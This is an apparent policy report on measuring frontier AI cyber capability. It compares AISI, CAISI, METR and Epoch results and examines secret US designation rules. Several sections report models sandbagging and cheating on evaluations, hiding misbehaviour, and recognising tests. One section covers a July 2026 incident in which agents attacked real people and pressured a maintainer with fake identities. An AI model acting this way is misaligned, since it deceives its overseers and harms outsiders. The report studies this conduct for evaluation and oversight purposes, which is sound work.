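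The other models tested by the AI Security Institute make the April result more convincing. GPT-5.4 also had ten attempts with the full budget, and four older models had five each. Together with Opus 4.6, these models had no successes in 40 attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10, and chance would produce a split that uneven only about 0.6% of the time. But some of the other models were much weaker, so this comparison shows that Mythos Preview was better than recent models as a group, not that it was much better than the best of them, which is what "jump" implies.

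AISI's May retest of Mythos Preview gave stronger evidence, since a 6 to 0 split against Opus 4.6 would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. Sample size is hardly a concern for Zero Energy. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only three attempts, two equal models would produce 12 successes in 12 against none in three only about 0.2% of the time. The reasons to doubt that result are the faulty router and the test's conditions, which more attempts would not fix.

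Counting steps gives testers more information about each attempt than recording only whether it succeeded. However, testers can't treat the 32 steps as 32 separate trials, because a model that gets stuck at step 18 never tries the next 14. AISI's April chart shows how much the attempts varied by giving the lowest and highest number of steps as well as the average.

Using several kinds of test reduces the risk of mistaking a lucky result for a general improvement. A model might do well on one cyber range because the range's main weakness is one the model can already exploit. It is less likely to be that lucky on capture-the-flag tasks, a second range and another organisation's tests as well. In April, AISI found that Mythos Preview improved on both capture-the-flag tasks and The Last Ones, and XBOW's experts separately found that it missed fewer vulnerabilities. Irregular found that GPT-6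 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three of Irregular's test suites, though by very different amounts.

But more tests also give an assessor more chances to find a dramatic result. If two models don't really differ, 20 unrelated tests still have about a 64% chance of producing at least one difference that is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. An assessor can guard against this by choosing the main test and writing down a prediction before the model arrives, as AISI did with Zero Energy, and by reporting the unremarkable results along with the striking one.

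Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gives a much broader view by combining many benchmarks into one score. Its statistical model adjusts for each benchmark's difficulty, so analysts can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. On this index, the leading models of 2026 have stayed close to the trend. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimated trend of 14 points a year since September 2024. Measured from GPT-5, Astra is about two points above the trend line, which is less than two months of progress.

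This is consistent with the British results, because a large advance in hacking has only a small effect on an index that covers many subjects. On cybersecurity benchmarks alone, Epoch AI itself put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead. An education ministry could reasonably treat these models as a continuation of a fast trend while the NCSC tells companies to rewrite their risk assessments.

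## Why a test can understate or overstate a model

Comparing a new model with a trend only works if the scores reflect what models can do. An error that affects every model equally does little harm, because the gap between models stays about the same. But an error that affects some models more than others can hide a capability jump or create a false one. Many common errors are uneven. For example, newer models gain more from a larger computing budget, and some models cheat much more than others.

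### Scores that are too low

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that when a model completes a task, testers know it can do at least that much. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model might have succeeded if tested differently. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 transcripts, the records of what models wrote and did during tests, and found problems including faulty use of tools and refusals to do the task. With only a pass-or-fail score, both would have looked like a lack of ability.

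A model may still refuse requests after its developer switches off the misuse filters, because the filters are often separate from the model. Testers can count refusals separately from other failures. To check for weak elicitation more generally, they can vary the prompts and tools and see whether the score rises. AISI's *Science of Evaluations* series has included a structured protocol for such experiments since July 2025.

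A small token budget also lowers scores. AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested the same models with a range of budgets. Models solved about 8% of AISI's self-contained cyber tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. No model finished The Last Ones, the 32-step company network, with a budget below 30 million. AISI would probably have missed the first complete takeover if it had allowed Mythos Preview only 10 million tokens in April.

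Longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 289 software and cyber tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in any successful run with the time a skilled person would need. When the human time doubled, token use rose by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 2. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks best distinguish the strongest models from each other.

For the best models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. That is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at AISI's February rate. So if testers gave an older model the small budget and a newer one the large budget, they could report a jump of more than a year between two equally capable models. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it exceeds the length of AISI's longest task in May.

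The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every 4.7 months with the smaller budget, for example, they would double about every 2.9 months with the larger one. Which budget is appropriate depends on what a government wants to know. To learn what criminals can do, it should use a budget that criminals could afford, which will grow as tokens get cheaper. To compare a model with its predecessors, it should give them all the same budgets.

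AISI now tests models with several token budgets and checks whether the score is still rising at the largest. If it is, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. This testing takes a lot of computing, because the budget must double each time to raise the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI is trying to find the smallest budget beyond which extra tokens no longer let a model complete harder tasks. On a set of healthcare questions, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, probably because extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

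A model might also do badly on purpose, perhaps to avoid restrictions on its use. Researchers call this sandbagging. A larger budget would not reveal the model's ability, because it would not be trying. In December 2025, AISI published a test of ten methods for detecting sandbagging. It used an auditing game, in which one team hides a model's abilities and another tries to find out which models are holding back.

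A new model's failure on a task its predecessor passed is weak evidence of sandbagging. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. Testers have more reason to suspect sandbagging when a model does badly on dangerous tasks but well on harmless ones that need the same skills.

### Scores that are too high

A model can get a high score without having the skill the testers wanted to measure. In December 2025, Hamin and Edelman published a study of cheating in tests that CAISI had already run. They defined cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how the testers built it. In "solution contamination", a model finds information that gives away the answer. In "grader gaming", it satisfies the automatic scoring program without doing the intended task.

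| Benchmark | How models cheated | Share of test records, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (capture-the-flag tasks) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the checks without properly fixing the fault | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (known software flaws), CAISI's version | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

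A score alone does not show whether a model solved a task or found the answer elsewhere. Cybench uses tasks from past hacking competitions, and competitors had published solutions to many of them. Its scoring program could not distinguish a model that broke into the system from one that found the right hidden string online. CAISI built a tool that uses a language model to search transcripts for signs of cheating, and people then checked each apparent success. They found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had got answers online three times and its earlier o3 model once. CAISI also found that it had accidentally left one answer in a file that models could read.

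CAISI's search can miss cases, so the percentages are minimums. But random spot checks would probably miss more, because the cases are rare and the records are often very long.

Cheating at these rates would hardly change an average over many tasks. It matters more when a government is looking for the first model to do something, because a single false success is enough to make a model look like the first. It also matters more in a small test. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench had 15 tasks, so each was worth almost seven percentage points, and several models had exploited the same loopholes.

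Models try to cheat much more often than they succeed. All 14 models in one of CAISI's analyses tried to guess the hidden string on at least one Cybench task, but none guessed correctly. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model in its study had tried to cheat in cyber tests. The study covered five models, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

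When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. AISI therefore reads the transcripts itself before it publishes a result. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in its published capability results, but it cannot rule out a case that its reviewers missed.

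It is unclear whether cheating exaggerates the progress from one generation of models to the next. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to try to cheat more often. On Cybench, only GPT-5 and o3, which were among the newer and more capable models, found answers online, but in just four cases. On CVE-Bench, the much older GPT-4o also cheated successfully. But a more capable model may be more likely to succeed when it tries to cheat, and harder to catch.

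Evaluators can prevent some cheating by closing loopholes, stating the rules clearly in the instructions and giving every model the same internet access, all of which Hamin and Edelman recommend. Clear rules also make it easier to tell cheating from misunderstanding, since some models in AISI's study seem to have mistaken a forbidden action for an allowed one.

A model can also appear more dangerous than it is without cheating, because the test was easier than the real world, as on AISI's undefended ranges. A transcript will not show this problem, because the model did nothing wrong. Evaluators have to list the differences between the test and the real world themselves, then build tests that remove the most important ones.

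### METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR got three very different estimates, depending on how it treated attempts to cheat.

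| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which can make the estimate too low because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for exploiting the test. When METR left these attempts out, it had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative about the model's limits. That is why the interval is so wide. Its upper end is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

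METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a gap that would represent about 19 months of progress at 4.2 months per doubling. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, while 270 hours would be far beyond any previous model. An assessor who chose the scoring rule after seeing the results could use the same runs to argue for no progress or for an enormous jump.

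METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so a clearer instruction might have changed Sol's horizon without any change in the model. METR's usual method therefore partly measures how willing a model is to follow rules, and a less capable but more obedient model could get a longer horizon than Sol.

METR still concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was reasonable for METR's purpose of judging whether Sol could fully automate AI research. But a government should not use that conclusion as independent evidence that Sol was on trend, because METR had partly assumed that it was.

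OpenAI reviewed METR's report before publication under a confidentiality agreement. METR said the review was meant to protect confidential information and had not changed its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The published report still describes Sol's cheating and concealment of misbehaviour, so OpenAI did not remove everything unflattering.

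### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software safely, to see what it could learn about its surroundings. AISI had tried to hide the clues, but the agent identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

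This showed what an agent could find out, but not how often models recognise ordinary tests or change their behaviour when they do. METR, which had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, gives some evidence about ordinary tests. It found that the model thought about the test environment a good deal. Counting such remarks probably underestimates how often models think about the test environment, since AISI's cheating study showed that they don't always write down the considerations behind an action.

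Evaluation awareness makes good behaviour in tests much weaker evidence of safety. A model that would misbehave in real use, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those, would pass at least 90% of its tests. A trustworthy model would pass all of them, so one pass hardly distinguishes the two. Even with ten independent tests, the first model would have about a 35% chance of passing them all (0.9^10). Repeating one recognisable test would help even less, because the model would probably recognise it each time.

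Evaluation awareness makes poor performance harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities could be deliberately underperforming, or "sandbagging". Success without cheating remains good evidence of ability, since knowing that a task is a test does not give a model the skill to do it. Evaluation awareness is therefore a bigger problem for a government trying to show that a model is harmless than for one trying to show that it can do something new.

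METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's cheating and concealment, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might be more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR's point is that pre-release testing can't distinguish a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour. Evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do that.

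### The incident at AISI in July 2026

A model can also misbehave more if it treats real people as part of a test. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that AI agents had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet.

AISI had been comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that some attempts had nearly succeeded and that people's caution had stopped them.

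AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of their sandbox. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran.

A week earlier, AISI's cheating study had described a warning sign, a model that ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test systems. AISI had accidentally made that model's task impossible. A similar mistake affected some of the July runs, in which faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. But other agents behaved the same way with all the information they needed, so the mistake explains only part of what happened.

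Mythos 5 went beyond the task in nine of its 43 runs and Sol in one of 35. These rates are unreliable because the runs influenced each other. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions that went beyond the task also came from one agent's sustained effort.

In August, AISI could not say how far the agents had believed they were in a simulation. It later restarted Mythos 5 from a summary of its actions and told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). Mythos 5 would agree that an attack was harmful and then carry on, often wrongly reasoning that the target was simulated.

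AISI called this motivated reasoning, meaning the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue. The restarts were also tests, so Mythos 5 may have had some reason to doubt what AISI told it. But that doesn't explain why it admitted that an attack would be harmful and then went ahead. If AISI is right, a developer can't dismiss bad behaviour in a test by saying the model thought no real people were involved.

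Anthropic also restarted Mythos 5 from one point in the transcript. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that it began the attack in 83% of restarts, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. These rates apply only to a situation in which Mythos 5 had already gone wrong, so the 83% is not an estimate of how often it would attack someone in ordinary use.

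AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute could resume most of its evaluation work. With help from the NCSC, AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring of tests, and changed how it designs tests and their environments. Models had internet access as standard in cyber tests before the incident, but AISI now requires a specific reason for allowing it.

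### Realistic tests and contained tests

A test without internet access may make a model look weaker than it would be in a criminal's hands. But a model with internet access can find published answers, which makes its score too high, and it can harm people outside the test. Cutting off the internet solves both problems but makes the test more artificial and perhaps easier for the model to recognise.

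Testers can allow only the connections a task needs, or they can simulate the outside world. AISI used simulations in a test of GPT-6 Astra, published in September. It found that Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The test put no real software project at risk, but a simulation takes work to build, and the model may notice that it is not real.

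Developers also influence how contained a test is. Dey reports in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* that Anthropic paused outside testing after its models had hacked real systems during evaluations. When it resumed in August, it told outside organisations to keep models with reduced cyber safeguards off the internet by default, check beforehand that the systems were secure, and monitor the models throughout.

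These precautions are sensible, but they make new results harder to compare with old ones. For example, AISI ran Zero Energy without the internet access it had previously allowed in its cyber tests. If a later model seems to fall short of the trend, testers will have to work out how much of the shortfall came from the new restrictions, which they could do by rerunning an older model under those restrictions.

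## The classified US threshold and its alternatives

Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, both the tests for a "covered frontier model" and the pass mark are classified. Outsiders therefore can't argue about the official US judgement on cyber capability in the way they can about AISI's Zero Energy result, for which AISI published its method and its mistakes.

### What section 3 of the order sets up

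Section 3 of the order, as published on the White House website, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes covered. The three bodies had to consult the president's science adviser, the Commerce Department (through NIST) and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy in the White House.

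The NSA director then makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and other officials from the Department of War. The Commerce Department is not among those consulted at this stage. Its agency NIST, the parent body of CAISI, had a say in designing the process but has no named role when the NSA applies it to a model.

The order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities", and the law firm Wilson Sonsini expects a definition to emerge inside the classified process. The firm also points out that the NSA has no deadline for answering a developer and has to share its assessments only "as appropriate". A company might learn that its model is covered without learning which result put it over the threshold.

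The threshold covers only cyber capability. A model that greatly helped novices to make a biological virus, or sped up AI research, would fall outside the designation unless it was also good at hacking. Even within cyber security, passing the threshold is different from making a jump, because a small improvement can be enough to pass it and a much larger one can fall just short. Once every leading model passes, the government will no longer be able to use the designation to distinguish between them.

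Section 3 also calls for a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help it choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. Wilson Sonsini reports that earlier drafts allowed 90 days of government access.

The order counts the 30 days back from the planned release to other trusted partners, though much of the press describes the period as 30 days before public release. The difference would have mattered for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to partner organisations in April with no plan to release it publicly. Under the order's wording, the government could have had the model before the partners did, whereas a period counted back from public release would never have started.

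Under the section's final clause, nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This gives developers limited protection. Wilson Sonsini notes that the clause does not address export controls, and that the president can still demand information from companies under other laws, as the Biden administration did with the Defense Production Act. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model would have little basis for challenging the decision, especially if it couldn't see the evidence.

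### What is known about the process since August

An official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, White House staff went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and that uninvited companies did not learn what was in it.

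Press accounts conflict over how much of the framework the developers had seen. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* says these companies had not seen details before the meeting. Both could be true if the draft was incomplete or the White House changed it afterwards. Gold (2026), in *White House to meet with top AI companies*, reports that the major companies worked closely with the White House on the framework but were unsure about its final form.

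Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who talked to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The government would store the models in high-security environments, keep detailed logs of who used them, and involve officials from several agencies in each review.

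The designation excludes open-weight models, even any that are as good at hacking as a covered model, so the lack of a designation is not evidence that a model is weak. Officials can test an open-weight model after its release, but by then the developer can't take it back. Testing before release would therefore be especially useful for these models.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This should make the results more accurate, since a later version can do things an earlier one could not, as AISI found with Mythos Preview. But it leaves less time to add protections or change the model if the NSA finds something alarming.

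The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. By early December there was no public sign that the NSA had designated any model. It may have designated one in secret, since the order does not require it to announce a decision.

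The public also doesn't know how many models the NSA has tested, whether any fell below the threshold, or whether any developer has asked for a determination. GPT-6 Astra is the obvious candidate for a model that crossed the threshold, because OpenAI gives it the company's highest cyber rating. But that rating doesn't show what the NSA decided, since OpenAI and the NSA may use different tests and thresholds.

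### How voluntary the process is

Critics argue that developers have little choice about taking part. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the public lost access to both models. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, and broadly on 9 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such steps amount to licensing, in "stark contradiction" to the clause in the June order.

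The legal part of this argument is weak because the clause only prevents officials from using section 3 to create a licensing system, and the Commerce Department used other powers. The practical part is much stronger, since a company that has just seen a competitor lose its newest products has good reason to agree when officials ask for a delay. But both cases came before the framework was finished, so they show how the administration acted without it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

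The threat of restrictions could make the designation less reliable. Wilson Sonsini considers a covered model a strong candidate for export controls. If developers agree, they have a reason to ask the NSA for a determination as late as they can, or not at all. The NSA might then see the most worrying models last. A commentary in the defence and foreign policy magazine War on the Rocks argues that the Anthropic episode shows the voluntary approach failing. It calls for the kind of review body that the order was written to avoid, and one of its reasons is that unpredictable pauses could push customers towards Chinese models.

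### The reported halt to CAISI's capability reports

CAISI's published work could have given outsiders something to compare with the NSA's secret findings. But about a week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing several people familiar with the matter, that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Such an instruction would not stop CAISI from testing models under its agreements with developers or from briefing other agencies.

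NIST has continued some public work on evaluation. On 27 July it launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). It will use exclusive data, which should make it less likely that a model has seen the answers in training. But these grades are no substitute for a detailed report on whether a particular model can carry out an attack. By early December there was no public sign of a CAISI report on GPT-6 Astra to compare with AISI's. That is consistent with the reported instruction, though CAISI might have had other reasons not to publish one.

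A halt would also hide CAISI's mistakes. When CAISI disclosed in December 2025 that models had cheated in its tests, outsiders could judge how much the cheating mattered. They cannot do this for tests whose results stay inside the government.

### What Senator Warner said about Mythos

The public can't check the most dramatic official claim about Mythos. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reports that Rudd told Warner directly, and that no government agency had publicly confirmed the claim.

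Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026) summarises a more modest account that an unnamed American official gave the Associated Press. According to the official, Mythos identified weaknesses in sensitive and secure government systems during a testing exercise that was part of Anthropic's Project Glasswing. That did not mean anyone had exploited them.

This supports part of what Warner said. It suggests that Mythos was tested on secure government systems and found flaws in them. It does not establish that Mythos broke in, that it succeeded against almost all classified systems, or that it did so within hours. The AP's report may not be independent confirmation either, because the unnamed official and Rudd may have been describing the same exercise.

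Even the scale of the claim is unclear. Warner referred to almost all of "our classified systems", while IBTimes UK also describes the claim as covering nearly every classified system the model "was tested against". The narrower claim would be true if the model got into nine of ten tested systems, even if the government had hundreds more that nobody tested. The public also does not know which version of Mythos the testers used, whether it started inside the networks, how much people helped it, or whether anyone was trying to stop it. The Zero Energy test showed how much such conditions matter.

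Warner's statement still deserves some weight, because he receives classified briefings as a senior member of the Intelligence Committee and he named a source who could have contradicted him. It is reasonable to believe that Rudd told him something alarming and that Mythos found serious flaws in at least some secure systems. But a minister who has only these accounts can't tell whether Mythos was a capability jump, since neither account compares it with an earlier model on the same systems.

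Reassuring claims can be just as hard to check. On 3 December, administration officials and AI companies repeated the government's assessment that the companies' recent discoveries do not pose an "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, the mathematics that protects data. As relayed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House statement gave no evidence for this conclusion. Anyone who discounts Warner's claim because its evidence is secret therefore has reason to be equally cautious about this one.

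### The arguments for and against secrecy

There are good reasons to keep the test tasks secret. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticizes the order but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Secret tasks are also less likely to end up in a model's training data. A Semafor columnist says the reviews are useful mainly because they give the government a head start on new offensive and defensive capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. He also thinks nobody has a reliable safety test yet, so critics are wrong to suspect the government of hiding one.

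Hickok objects that almost nobody outside the process can check the threshold. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. She also sees no way to get the criteria or results through freedom of information requests. Researchers can't find out where the threshold is, how officials set it, or whether they apply it consistently.

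The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on the NSA director's power both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it, which leaves nobody outside the agency with the knowledge and authority to catch an error. This is a realistic worry, because even good testers make mistakes. AISI missed the faulty router in Zero Energy even though it knew it would publish the results.

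The reasons for hiding the test tasks don't justify all of the secrecy. Constantin reports that the framework is not classified, and Axios expected it to cover issues including confidentiality and intellectual property. The White House could publish those rules without revealing any exploits. In biology, AISI already publishes scores while withholding its high-risk tasks.

Secrecy is easier to justify for the exact threshold than for the list of covered models. A developer that knew the threshold could aim for a result just below it. A list could show thieves which models are most worth stealing, but developers already advertise their strongest models, and OpenAI has published its rating of GPT-6 Astra. Even if the threshold stayed secret, the NSA could report how many models it had tested and how many had passed.

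Secrecy also affects competition. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports critics' warning that the government may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start. Smaller companies can't plan for when their models reach the threshold, and they don't know how to become a trusted partner, though many would probably fall outside the framework for now because their models are less advanced. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could use early access to reward allies. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to detect it.

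The Federation of American Scientists proposes a compromise in which the Department of Defense would appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a centre run by MITRE, which already have secure facilities and technical staff. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The assessors could look for a mistake like the faulty router without making the tests public, so the proposal addresses the best argument for secrecy. They would not depend on developers for money, but they work under contract for the department that includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The extra review would take time, and the government has a model for at most 30 days before the partners get it.

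### Published findings, legal classes and company ratings

Britain, the European Union and OpenAI each have another way to officially judge a model. The three differ in what they measure and how much they publish.

| Approach | What it establishes | Who decides | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| US designation | Whether cyber capability passes a secret threshold | NSA director | No designation so far |
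| AISI's findings | What a model did in particular tests | AISI reports; the NCSC and ministers draw conclusions | Results, methods and known faults |
| EU classification | Whether a model belongs to the class with systemic risk | The developer's notification or a Commission decision | The criteria, and a list that the Commission must publish |
| OpenAI's Critical rating | Whether a model reaches a level of danger that OpenAI has defined | OpenAI | The definition, the rating and the evidence OpenAI chooses to release |

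AISI's approach is the most useful for judging whether a model is a jump. Its reports compare models on the same tests and give the number of attempts, the budget and the faults it found. Readers who disagree about what counts as a jump can draw their own conclusions from the same results. But an AISI report has no automatic legal effect, so officials can ignore it. AISI also can't publish findings about a model it never received.

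The EU starts with the resources used to build a model. Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

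A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token of training text. A model with 400 billion parameters would therefore reach the threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens (6 × 400 billion × 4.2 trillion ≈ 10^25). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and it can argue that the model should not be in the class despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using evidence such as benchmark results and the number of users.

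A compute threshold is useful to a regulator because developers can calculate the figure before training ends and the same number applies to every developer. The EU class also covers more than cyber risks and can include open-weight models, which the American framework reportedly leaves out.

Compute is a poor way to identify a capability jump, however. Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview almost certainly both passed the threshold, so the classification doesn't distinguish between them. The figure also leaves out the compute a model uses to perform a task. Opus 4.6 got much further through The Last Ones with a bigger token budget and no further training. As training methods improve, a model below the threshold may be able to do what once took a much larger one. The Commission could deal with that problem by using its power to designate smaller models, but officials would need good evidence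 of what those models can do.

OpenAI bases its thresholds directly on dangerous abilities. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model is "Critical" in cyber security if it can independently find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for Astra, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*. It paused work with the model wherever that work did not meet its stricter security rules, and confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

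In August, OpenAI tightened security because the model might be Critical, without waiting for proof. This is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty, and a government could use the same rule when a new model beats all its tests and nobody has had time to build harder ones. The drawback is that people may misread "cannot rule out" as a finding that the model has reached the threshold.

Outside tests give mixed support for the final rating. Astra's success on Zero Energy fits the definition quite well, but nobody was defending that network, and Astra solved none of Irregular's "Elite" challenges. How well Astra meets the definition therefore depends on what counts as a "well-protected" target, which OpenAI decides itself.

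The company also has commercial reasons to rate a model too low or too high. A low rating would let it release a model with fewer restrictions, while a high one may attract customers who want the most powerful system. Marketing is unlikely to fully explain the Critical rating, since OpenAI had to pause some of its work as a result. Other companies can define their levels differently, so two developers might give the same rating to very different models.

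Under the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September, outside auditors will mainly assess whether the companies' internal controls and detection systems work (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). The companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of December 2026, though the accord has no formal means of enforcement. An auditor might confirm that OpenAI monitors Astra properly without testing whether the model deserves its rating.

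## Comparing one government's results with another's

Foreign officials can compare results that two governments publish, though they can't check a secret American designation. In the clearest case, Britain's AISI and the United States' CAISI both tested two Chinese models in 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which is made by the Beijing company Z.ai (Zhipu AI). Both models are open-weight, so neither agency needed a developer's permission. AISI put them 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks, while CAISI's estimates ranged from 4 to 8 months. Most of the difference comes from what each agency chose to measure.

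### The lag estimates

Both agencies measure a lag by finding an American model that performs about as well as the Chinese one and counting the months between their release dates. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

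DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, a lag of five months. On the network range The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier. The headline estimate of 4 to 7 months therefore understates DeepSeek's lag. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or because it can't sustain a long plan.

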